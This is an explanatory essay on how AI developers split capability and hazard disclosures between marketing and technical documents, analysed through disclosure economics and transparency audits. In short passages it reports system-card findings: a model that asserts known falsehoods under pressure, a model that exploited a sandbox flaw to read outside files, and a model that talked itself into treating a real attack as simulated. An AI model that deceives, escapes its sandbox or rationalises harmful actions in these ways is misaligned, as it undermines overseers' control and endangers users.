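# How AI companies disclose capabilities and hazards in marketing and in technical documents

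## The documents in which AI companies describe their models

Companies that build large AI models describe each one in two kinds of public material. Promotional material, such as launch posts, advertisements, product pages and executives' statements, is short and meant to win users, customers or attention. Technical documentation is longer and drier, and explains how the company tested the model, what the model can do, what harm it could cause and what protections are in place. Companies often release both on the same day, but the balance of good and bad news differs a great deal between them.

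This split raises three questions: what belongs in each channel, what readers understand of it, and what happens to both when companies keep redefining the dangers they track. The second is about comprehension, meaning whether readers can correctly state or use what a company has told them, not whether they like or trust it.

### The set of documents around one release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic vets the organizations that want to use it.

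Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), begins with achievements. Anthropic writes that in prerelease testing the models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The post then explains how Fable and Mythos differ before turning to speed and price. Safety and alignment get a paragraph in the introduction and one of the post's eight headings.

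Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for finding software vulnerabilities and cites a test called CVE Rediscovery, which measures how many of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities a model can find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, a relative gain of about a tenth. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that the new model is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other evaluations. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) includes the footnote, but the bug-finding passage in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the percentages without it. A security team choosing between the two models would probably find the footnote more useful than the headline figure, though the figure is not false.

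Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, is for people deciding whether to buy. It has prices, six use cases, a table comparing the model's test scores with those of rivals, and customers' comments. The section on safeguards is two short paragraphs. Anthropic's plainest statement about danger is easy to miss. It appears further down, among the frequently asked questions, and is blunt for a sales page: the model's abilities "could be misused to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons."

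In the score table's Fable 5.2 column, both cybersecurity scores and the protein design score belong to Mythos 5.2, as labels in the cells show. Someone buying Fable therefore sees, in those rows, the results of a version that has different safeguards and is unavailable to most buyers.

Anthropic refers readers of the product page to the system card for the evidence behind the safeguards. Giving general readers a short summary and a pointer to a fuller document is called layered disclosure. Anthropic's June 2026 launch post for Fable 5 also did this, with a more specific pointer. The post summarized in a sentence or two how often the model misbehaved in tests (rarely, and about as often as Opus 4.8) and gave the number of the system card section with the details.

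A system card is the long document that a frontier developer (one whose models are among the most capable) publishes with a model. It describes tests of the model's capabilities and dangers, the safeguards, and the decision to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, came out ten weeks before the 5.2 launch and runs to more than 200 pages. Its executive summary opens with promotion, crediting the model with advancing the frontier in coding and knowledge work, but the chapters run in nearly the reverse order of a launch post. Catastrophic risks come first, then cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's conduct when it acts through software tools, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and its possible welfare. The chapter on capabilities starts on page 166.

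The card also includes findings that would be unlikely to appear in marketing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. An outside tester observed the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, to read files outside it.

Anthropic also publishes a third kind of technical document, the risk report. A system card accompanies each release, while a risk report assesses the overall danger posed by all the company's models. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, and a new one appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One of Anthropic's risk reports has appendices on how the company monitors its staff's use of Claude and how it protects model weights,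 the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic redacted another appendix entirely.

All of these documents build on the safety framework, a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tracks and what it does when a model becomes capable enough to pose one. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and is the ninth since 2023. Its central table has three columns: levels of ability that call for stronger protection, what Anthropic plans to do at each, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not bind itself to the third column because it reasons that a developer who pauses alone may leave AI development to less careful ones. The policy also sets out the purpose of risk reports, which must include the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

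In December 2025 Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations and covers cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. These categories overlap with those in the first framework but are not identical, so even a reference to one company's risk categories needs to name the document and its date.

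### Capability, hazard and risk

A company can truthfully report an alarming ability and a low risk in the same paragraph. Applying the terms to one example from the 5.1 system card helps show how.

A capability is something a model can do. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. Both scores exceed 0.80, the threshold Anthropic had set for notable ability. A hazard is a capability or behavior that could cause harm. The hazard here is that the model might help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic files it under the risk category of chemical and biological weapons. A risk category is a named class of hazard that a framework tracks.

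Anthropic has set two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and its framework requires stronger protection when a model reaches either one. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-class specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

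Safeguards are measures meant to keep a hazard from causing harm. For CB-1 they include classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen), controls on who may be exempted from the screening, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and security against theft of the weights. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given who uses the model and which safeguards are in place. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk in this category as "low, but still not negligible," and refers readers to its risk report for the reasons.

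The distinction explains why Fable and Mythos call for different statements about risk even though they are the same model. They have identical weights and would have the same capabilities without safeguards, but their protections and users differ.

Test scores do not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In another of the CB-1 tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would evade the screening used by gene synthesis companies. Anthropic writes that it increasingly doubts whether success on this test indicates that the designs would work in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the test from future cards. It also admits that it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. As a precaution, it treated earlier models as having passed, and it applies the same protections to Mythos 5.1 because that model is generally more capable than they were. In a provisional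 classification like this, the developer treats a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot rule that out.

Anthropic is firmer in the executive summary of the same card, where it writes that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. A reader who stops there will mistake a precaution for a finding. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of another card, for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the body had "very low." The summary of a technical document can therefore be less precise than its body, even before anyone in marketing shortens the text.

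### Where model cards and system cards came from

Short, structured documents about AI models came before the 200-page ones. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, credits the model card to Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, who proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits in a structured format. The proposed contents included unintended uses that the developer could foresee, and performance broken down by the groups of people affected. Others have suggested a format closer to the Nutrition Facts panel on American food packaging, and the software company Twilio has produced an "AI Nutrition Facts" label. Food labels are brief, and they carry the same lines on every product, so shoppers can compare products. AI documentation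 has mostly lacked that consistency. For example, the agency points out that Meta gave percentages for each source of training data in the card for its first LLaMA model but only a vague description for LLaMA 2.

Meta researchers introduced their version of the system card in February 2022. They argued that models are rarely used on their own, and that when a product combines several models with other software, a card for each model would not explain what the whole product does. Their system card describes, step by step, how a system turns an input into a ranking or a prediction.

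Companies have used the name "system card" for different things. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, by the AI Research Center (tairc), contrasts OpenAI's card for GPT-5 with Anthropic's practice. OpenAI's card described a product in which a router sent each request to a faster model or a slower reasoning model, with smaller models as fallbacks. Anthropic uses the term for a document about a model release, including its evaluations and the decision to deploy it. No standard defines the term, and tairc concludes that a developer has to state what it counts as the system. The Fable product page suggests that this matters in practice, because a buyer has to read the cell labels to learn which configuration earned which score.

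### Who reads them

When NTIA, a US agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, organizations disagreed about whom these documents are for. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had prospective users in mind, while Mozilla was thinking of regulators beginning an investigation. The Association for Computing Machinery wanted experts and trained members of the community to be able to evaluate a model's effects, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something the average person could understand. A group of Berkeley researchers objected that long model cards and system cards, though important, were not serving users or affected communities.

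*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies, and argues that no single format can serve every group of readers equally well. A dense technical report suits researchers but is inaccessible to most other people, while a document written to satisfy a compliance rule may be of little help to a business that wants to use the model. The paper also distinguishes documentation from transparency, since a company can keep thorough internal records and publish little of them.

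Consumers and business buyers naturally turn first to promotional material, and often they will read nothing else. Some of what they need from it is practical safety information. On the Fable page, Anthropic tells business customers that it keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It also tells developers who build on the model that they must configure what happens when a safeguard blocks a request, whereas in most Claude applications an older model answers automatically.

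Researchers and specialist commentators read the technical documents closely enough to dispute them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's judgment that the new model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have counted as crossing it. He rejected the company's conclusion on a different threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up research, citing an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that AI was already accelerating such work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Making that objection requires knowledge of the framework, the card and the outside evaluation.

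Most people will learn about the technical documents second-hand, if at all, and journalists decide which parts they hear about. Coverage of the August 2026 risk report mostly led with Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* focused instead on an eleven-month lapse in one of Anthropic's main biological safeguards, which the company had disclosed in section 4, and treated it as the most serious thing in the report.

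Investors look for something different in these documents. On the day the risk report came out, the brokerage Webull carried Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reported that Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its products. In a risk report, that is evidence about a hazard, the acceleration of AI research, but a shareholder may see it as good news about productivity.

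Regulators and legislators also use these documents, some of which are now required by law, and a company that discloses more gives them more to quote. In a letter to Anthropic about incidents during its model evaluations, Rep. Casar's office quoted the company's account of how Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The office also used Anthropic's dates to show that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

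## Theory: why companies disclose bad news or stay silent

Companies sometimes publish bad news about their products when no law requires it, even though critics can use it. Rep. Casar's office, for example, drew on Anthropic's own disclosures for a critical letter. Economists have had an explanation since 1981, known as unraveling. If sellers cannot lie, disclosure costs nothing, and buyers assume the worst of any seller that stays silent, then every seller except the worst will disclose voluntarily.

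### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist, who has no honest competitor. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman with several facts to report. Buyers suspect that any fact he omits is unfavorable, so he does best by telling them everything.

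Suppose that four AI developers, A to D, sell models that differ only in a hazard score, where 0 is harmless and 100 is as dangerous as possible. Their scores are 10, 60, 70 and 80. Buyers know the four scores but not which developer has which, and they will pay $100 minus $1 for each point of hazard they expect. If nobody publishes a score, buyers expect the average, 55, and pay $45 for any of the models. A therefore publishes its score and gets $90. The three developers that remain silent have a higher average hazard, so B has a reason to publish too.

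| Still silent | Average hazard | Price of a silent model | Next to publish | Price after publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 55 | $45 | A | $90 |
| B, C, D | 70 | $30 | B | $40 |
| C, D | 75 | $25 | C | $30 |
| D | 80 | $20 | nobody gains | $20 |

C publishes its unflattering score of 70 only so that buyers won't mistake its model for D's. D gets $20 whether or not it publishes its score, because buyers can work out the score by elimination.

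Each of these assumptions fails in the AI industry, for a different reason. If they all held, a law against lying would leave little need for a law compelling disclosure.

### Facts that nobody can check

Grossman's sellers make claims that a third party can verify, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor can't be verified this way, because nobody has defined "best." A score on a public test is fairly close to the diamond's weight, at least when outsiders can run the same test on the same model. A statement that catastrophic risk is low is closer to the doctor's claim, because it rests on the company's internal judgments. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, one researcher's reading of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that an outsider should be able to follow each step from a measured behavior to a safety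 claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to rely on the company's judgment.

Grossman proposes warranties as a remedy when quality is hard to verify. A carmaker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers can be suspicious of a carmaker that won't. Warranties seem unlikely to work for the worst AI hazards, because an attack that a model made easier may be hard to trace to it, and the damage could exceed anything the developer could pay.

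Buyers also need to know that a report is complete. In Milgrom's basic model, they can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card cannot, and they often don't know how many tests the developer ran. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyzes what a sender does when readers can't check for completeness. A nearly optimal strategy is to claim a somewhat inflated result and release data that looks like what an honest sender would report if the claim were true. Having more data helps the sender do this, even if the extra data is uninformative.

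### Disclosure that costs something

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a disclosure cost stops unraveling only if it outweighs what the seller gains by disclosing. In the example above, if publishing a score costs $3, A, B and C still publish. If it costs $25, only A does, because B would net $15 by publishing, while a silent model sells for $30. D gains the most, since buyers can no longer tell it from B and C.

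Disclosure can harm AI companies by causing delay and through what rivals, attackers or officials do with the information. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, noted in comments to a California working group that delay becomes more expensive as models improve, because better models earn more. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information sharing between AI labs and the US government to prove insufficient as the drawbacks of transparency grow.

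Disclosing bad news can also hurt some companies more than others for reasons unrelated to hazard. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes a US government order over Anthropic's Fable that followed a call from another company, which had found a way around the model's guardrails. In the think tank's view, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but it received a vastly different response. A developer that expects harsh treatment has a reason to keep quiet even if its model is no worse than anyone else's, so its silence doesn't prove that the model scored badly.

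### Readers who are not suspicious enough

Unraveling also depends on buyers treating silence as a sign of higher hazard. If they keep assuming that any model whose seller stays silent has the average hazard of 55, A still publishes, but B, C and D would each get $45 by saying nothing, more than any of them would get by publishing.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people treat silence as bad news. In their game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Players also reported what they believed about each other. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers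 underestimated how unfavorable the withheld information was.

Senders withheld information because they correctly judged that receivers would not penalize them for it. The finding about feedback is discouraging for AI, because readers of a system card rarely learn later what it left out.

*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a related experiment in which senders had two attributes to disclose instead of one. Senders revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anyone who disclosed only one attribute. But receivers were no more suspicious than when there was a single attribute. If readers of AI documents behave the same way, they will be less suspicious than they should be of a model card that reports on cyberattacks but omits biological risks.

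### A scale that keeps changing

The four developers had one score, and everyone agreed that lower was better. With AI tests, whether a result is good news often depends on the reader. A high score for finding software vulnerabilities is good news to a security team and bad news to someone worried about attacks. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to publish some alarming results, and a missing result may mean only that the model did poorly on the test.

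A changing scale does more damage, because companies can then have innocent reasons for not reporting a result. Anthropic may well be right to drop its DNA-fragment test, but readers of the next system card won't be able to tell what the score would have been. They face the same problem when a company renames a rating or merges it into another category.

Suppose, in the example with free disclosure and suspicious buyers, that there is an even chance that any developer has retired the test for a reason unrelated to its score. Buyers cannot tell which developers have. A and B still publish when they have a score, but C and D do better by hiding theirs. The models without a published score have an average hazard of about 62, so each sells for about $38. Compared with full disclosure, C gains $8 and D gains $18. A loses when it has retired the test for an unrelated reason, because its very safe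 model then sells for $38 instead of $90.

It is still reasonable for readers to be suspicious of an omission here, but suspicion is now a less reliable guide to whether the developer is hiding bad news. It becomes somewhat more reliable if the developer reports the old rating next to the new one for a release or two, because the omission is then no longer ambiguous.

### When a warning is credible

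Much of what companies say about hazards cannot be checked. Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and nobody can enforce its truth. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such messages can still be informative when the two sides want similar things. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic 1982 model, as summarized in *The Confidence Game* (2026), messages become less informative as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until they convey nothing ("babbling"). Careful and careless developers alike want customers to think their models are safe, so hearing "our model is safe" should not change anybody's mind much. Later models leave more room for honesty, because lying may be costly or the sender may want to build credibility over repeated dealings.

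A warning about one's own product seems different, since it appears to go against the company's interest. Whether it really does depends on three quantities:

- *b* is what the company gains by warning, for example attention or a reputation for powerful technology.
- *c* is what the warning costs it in lost sales, extra safeguards or unwelcome regulation.
- *s* is the penalty it expects for keeping quiet about a real hazard that may later come to light.

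A company with a harmless model has no such penalty to fear, so it warns only if *b* is greater than *c*. A company with a hazardous model warns if *b* + *s* is greater than *c*. The warning distinguishes between them only when

*b* < *c* < *b* + *s*.

A warning might cost a company $10 million and bring in attention worth $4 million, while staying silent about a hazard carries an expected penalty of $15 million. In that case, a company with a hazardous model warns and a company without one doesn't, so readers can believe the warning. If the attention is worth $12 million, both companies warn and readers learn nothing. Critics who call hazard warnings advertising are in effect claiming that the attention is worth more than the warning costs (*b* > *c*). If the attention is worth $4 million but the penalty falls to $5 million, neither company warns. Credibility therefore depends partly on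 liability and on the chance that someone will find the hazard independently, regardless of how the warning is worded.

In a 2023 brief that applies the idea to AI, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it fails to follow through. The brief describes four kinds. A company can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models. It can spend money upfront on testing facilities, or accept later costs, such as continuing verification. It can also make an upfront investment that it can recoup over time, such as in models that are easier to interpret. Some of these signals reveal little about a particular model. A company that has built an expensive testing laboratory has shown that it takes testing seriously, but it would have spent the same money whether its next model turned out hazardous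 or harmless.

University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release broadly because of the model's hacking abilities. This warning is more credible than the same words in a launch post for a product anyone can buy, because a company with an ordinary model would be reluctant to give up general sales. It is hard to say how much more credible, since selected partners still got access and outsiders do not know what a broad release would have earned.

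Signals can also become less informative over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for, and how the signal's meaning shifts once there are incentives to abuse it. If warnings turn out to attract customers, companies with less to warn about will start issuing them.

Promises about future conduct raise a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about states rather than companies, distinguishes costly signals from steps that make it difficult or impossible to go back on a promise. A safety framework does little to stop a company from going back on its promises, because the company can rewrite the framework.

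### What to expect from short and long documents

Milgrom's second result fits promotional material well. If buyers can take in only *k* of *N* facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman truthfully reports the *k* most favorable. Buyers who understand this assume that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact they saw.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues tested this with 414 students in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026). A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew balls from it marked A, B, C or D. In red urns, 45% of the balls were marked A, compared with 10% in yellow urns. The sender chose which balls to show to a receiver, who then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, and senders for high ones. Depending on the treatment, senders could show one ball or up to three, and they drew either as many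 balls as they could show, ten, or fifty. Receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn.

When senders drew only as many balls as they could show, they hid some of the bad ones and showed about two-thirds of the total. When they drew fifty, they showed nearly as many as they could, because they could pick the best. Receivers who saw a single A put the chance that the urn was red at 82% if the sender had drawn only that ball, which is almost exactly right, and at 64% if the sender had drawn fifty. But fifty draws from a yellow urn produce at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if every sender showed the best ball, the right answer would be close to 50%.

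Not every sender consistently showed their best balls. In the treatment where senders showed three of their fifty balls, 17% avoided showing misleadingly good balls when the urn was yellow. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the group that consistently showed the best. Even allowing for these senders, receivers were too trusting. They rated an equally good three-ball message about 28 points lower out of 100 when the sender had fifty balls rather than three, but they should have rated it about 43 points lower.

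A launch post shows only a few results (small *k*) out of many available (large *N*). Theory predicts that these results will be accurate but unrepresentative, and the experiment suggests that readers will discount them too little. Requiring a minimum number of results would not help much because, as Farina and colleagues point out, senders with plenty of evidence already show as many results as they can. In a system card *k* is much larger, so theory predicts more bad news, and readers should treat a conspicuous gap as a bad sign. This depends on readers knowing which tests the developer ran and what the ratings mean, and a long document does not guarantee either.

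These models predict the direction of effects but not their size, so they cannot show how much real companies withhold. Nor can they show whether a security team trusts a system card as much as a student in an experiment trusts a ball drawn from an urn. They also mostly take the evidence as given, although a developer can choose which tests to run, and one that never tests for a hazard has no bad result to hide.

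## What audits of published documents find

Companies publish good news about their models more readily than bad news, much as the economic theory predicts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that 12 of the 13 developers it examined published capability test results when they released their flagship model. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did the same for risk tests. The researchers' explanation is that capability scores help to sell a model, while risk results could encourage lawsuits.

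The index is an audit, in which researchers read what companies disclose and score it against a fixed list. Audits can show how much companies publish about hazards and what they tend to leave out. But the scores depend heavily on what the researchers decide to count, and two audits have given the same company nearly opposite grades.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, and has 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern how people get and use it.

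For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. They then sent the scores to the companies, which could correct or add to the record. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Nine of the 13 companies listed the risks they had considered, and eight listed the safeguards they had built into their models. Only three published evidence of how well those safeguards worked.

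The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported this as a decline in disclosure, which explains part of the fall, but most of it probably has other causes.

The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged from 2024. They added 55 and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

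The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points. The nine companies in both editions averaged roughly 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about 6 points, compared with 17 for the full set. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

Finally, fewer companies cooperated in 2025. In 2024 all nine of those companies prepared their own reports for the researchers. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers used public sources to compile reports for them and for the four newcomers. Reports that companies prepared themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, partly because companies used them to release unpublished information. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*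 (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. This drop may be better evidence of declining openness than the average score.

The clearest evidence of declining disclosure comes from companies that withheld information they had disclosed the year before. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its cloud provider, but neither did so in 2025. Wan and colleagues present these cases as examples, not as a measure of how common such reversals are.

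The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026. That month, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised readers to interpret the fall from 58 to 40 points with care because the criteria had changed. The scores are for models that were flagships in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they are a poor guide to the documents published with current models.

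The index also offers some evidence that companies disclose more when buyers demand it. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. But Amazon, which is among the four that sell mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

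Some companies said they withheld information because disclosing it would put them at a disadvantage. Google declined to say how much computing power it used, arguing that rivals could combine the figure with other details to work out its methods. It acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of model cards, many by individuals or small teams. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) recorded whether 100 of these cards covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out.

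More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias and fairness, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning whether people can tell why a model produces a given output. Developers who mentioned safety or bias often did so superficially. The paper describes coverage of several critical topics as below 50%, but its text gives a figure that low only for interpretability.

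The cards were also hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes a similar problem with system cards, whose sections, metrics and risk categories differ from company to company.

Mamirov and colleagues also graded 50 models automatically. Their program searches the web for documentation on each topic, and three language models then vote on whether the treatment is detailed, superficial or missing. xAI scored about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 on the Stanford index. Much of this gap could come from differences in what the two grades cover. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the *Atlas* grade, while a third of the Stanford indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs, where xAI earned at most three points. But the *Atlas* paper reports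 no check of the automated grades against human ones, so grading errors may explain some of the gap.

A much larger audit suggests that the 100 cards in the *Atlas* were better than most. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and related topics. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%, but in 52,983 of those the developer had left the default template unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risks, so counting headings alone would have produced a figure more than six times as high.

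Even the completed sections were often vague. Some developers wrote only that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion." The card for one text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk without explaining that a fraudster might use them.

Rao and colleagues then compared the risks in these cards with two other sources. The MIT Risk Repository listed 967 risks from 43 research and industry frameworks. The AI Incident Database held 869 incidents, mostly compiled from news reports. The table shows five categories as a share of all the risks or incidents in each source.

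| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' list | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about problems they could observe in the model itself. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned, and technical failures and limitations made up 37%. These two categories also account for about half of recorded incidents. But developers rarely mentioned fraud and other malicious uses, which depend on what people do with a model after its release.

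The percentages don't measure how likely or serious each risk is. Developers often copy one another's cards, and Rao and colleagues included the copies in this comparison, so a widely copied card has a large influence. News reports also cover sudden harms more than slow ones, which may explain why social and economic harms are scarce among the incidents. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract and sort the risks, and its output matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 50. Sorting errors alone probably can't explain the gap between 4% and 22% for malicious use.

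The catalog mainly shows how developers document their models when a platform offers a template and nobody checks whether they fill it in. It does not show that frontier developers neglect misuse, which appears early in Anthropic's 5.1 system card.

### FactSheets for public agencies

Readers cannot tell from the documents alone why information is missing. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues therefore also interviewed people who write and use the documents.

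One study examined the AI FactSheet, a form created by the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. Vendors that sell AI to public agencies use it to answer 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public organizations have used the form. Vendors must complete it to join the coalition, which publishes the completed forms in a searchable registry. A completed form therefore informs one agency's purchasing decision and also advertises the product to other agencies.

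Kuehnert and colleagues obtained 39 completed FactSheets, some of which were not public. They scored the answers with a rubric from the digital rights group CDT, in which a score of 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means substantive disclosure. Two researchers scored each answer separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

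Vendors did best at describing intended uses and their limits, for which 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score and ten got the middle one. One vendor in the lowest group wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images." A vendor in the middle group said it had trained its permit-review tool on project files from municipal permitting departments but did not name the municipalities.

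Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results. In 18 of these, the vendor mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Vendors that did give numbers usually said little about how they got them. One claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing," and none reported results on a publicly available dataset.

Some vendors answered the performance question with a business benefit instead. One reported that its product cut the time to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. That saving may well matter to an agency, but it does not measure how often the reports are wrong.

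In the interviews, vendors openly said they treated the form as marketing. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet, and another wanted more room to show how its product differed from competitors'. Some agency staff had similar priorities. A finance specialist at a city agency cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. Other staff wanted much more technical detail, especially about training data, so vendors faced conflicting demands.

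The vendors held back technical detail mostly for competitive reasons. Anything they send to a government may become public under freedom-of-information laws, where rivals could read it. They regarded their prompts and their methods of adapting models as valuable secrets, and they worried that competitors could reverse-engineer a product from a detailed description. Small firms without legal departments worried most about these risks.

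Other vendors could not have answered fully. Many build their products on models from larger companies and don't know what data went into them. They have little to pass on because the developers of foundation models disclose little themselves. In the Stanford index, these developers scored only 15% on average for disclosing the basic properties of their training data.

An agency therefore can't tell from a blank answer whether the vendor is hiding something embarrassing, protecting a trade secret or simply doesn't know.

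Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should not treat a FactSheet as an evaluation, and advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the sheets alone. They argue that the form is more useful for starting a dialogue. A vendor that claims to control bias through "mandatory human review" tells an agency very little, but the agency can then ask what the reviewers look for. One agency official described a vendor that attempted an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. The researchers recommend independent audits, trial deployments and testing for evaluation, and suggest that agencies share their experiences with one another.

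This is a sensible way to use a weak document, but the only evidence that dialogue fills the gaps is participants' accounts. The researchers did not measure whether agencies that asked follow-up questions learned more or bought better systems.

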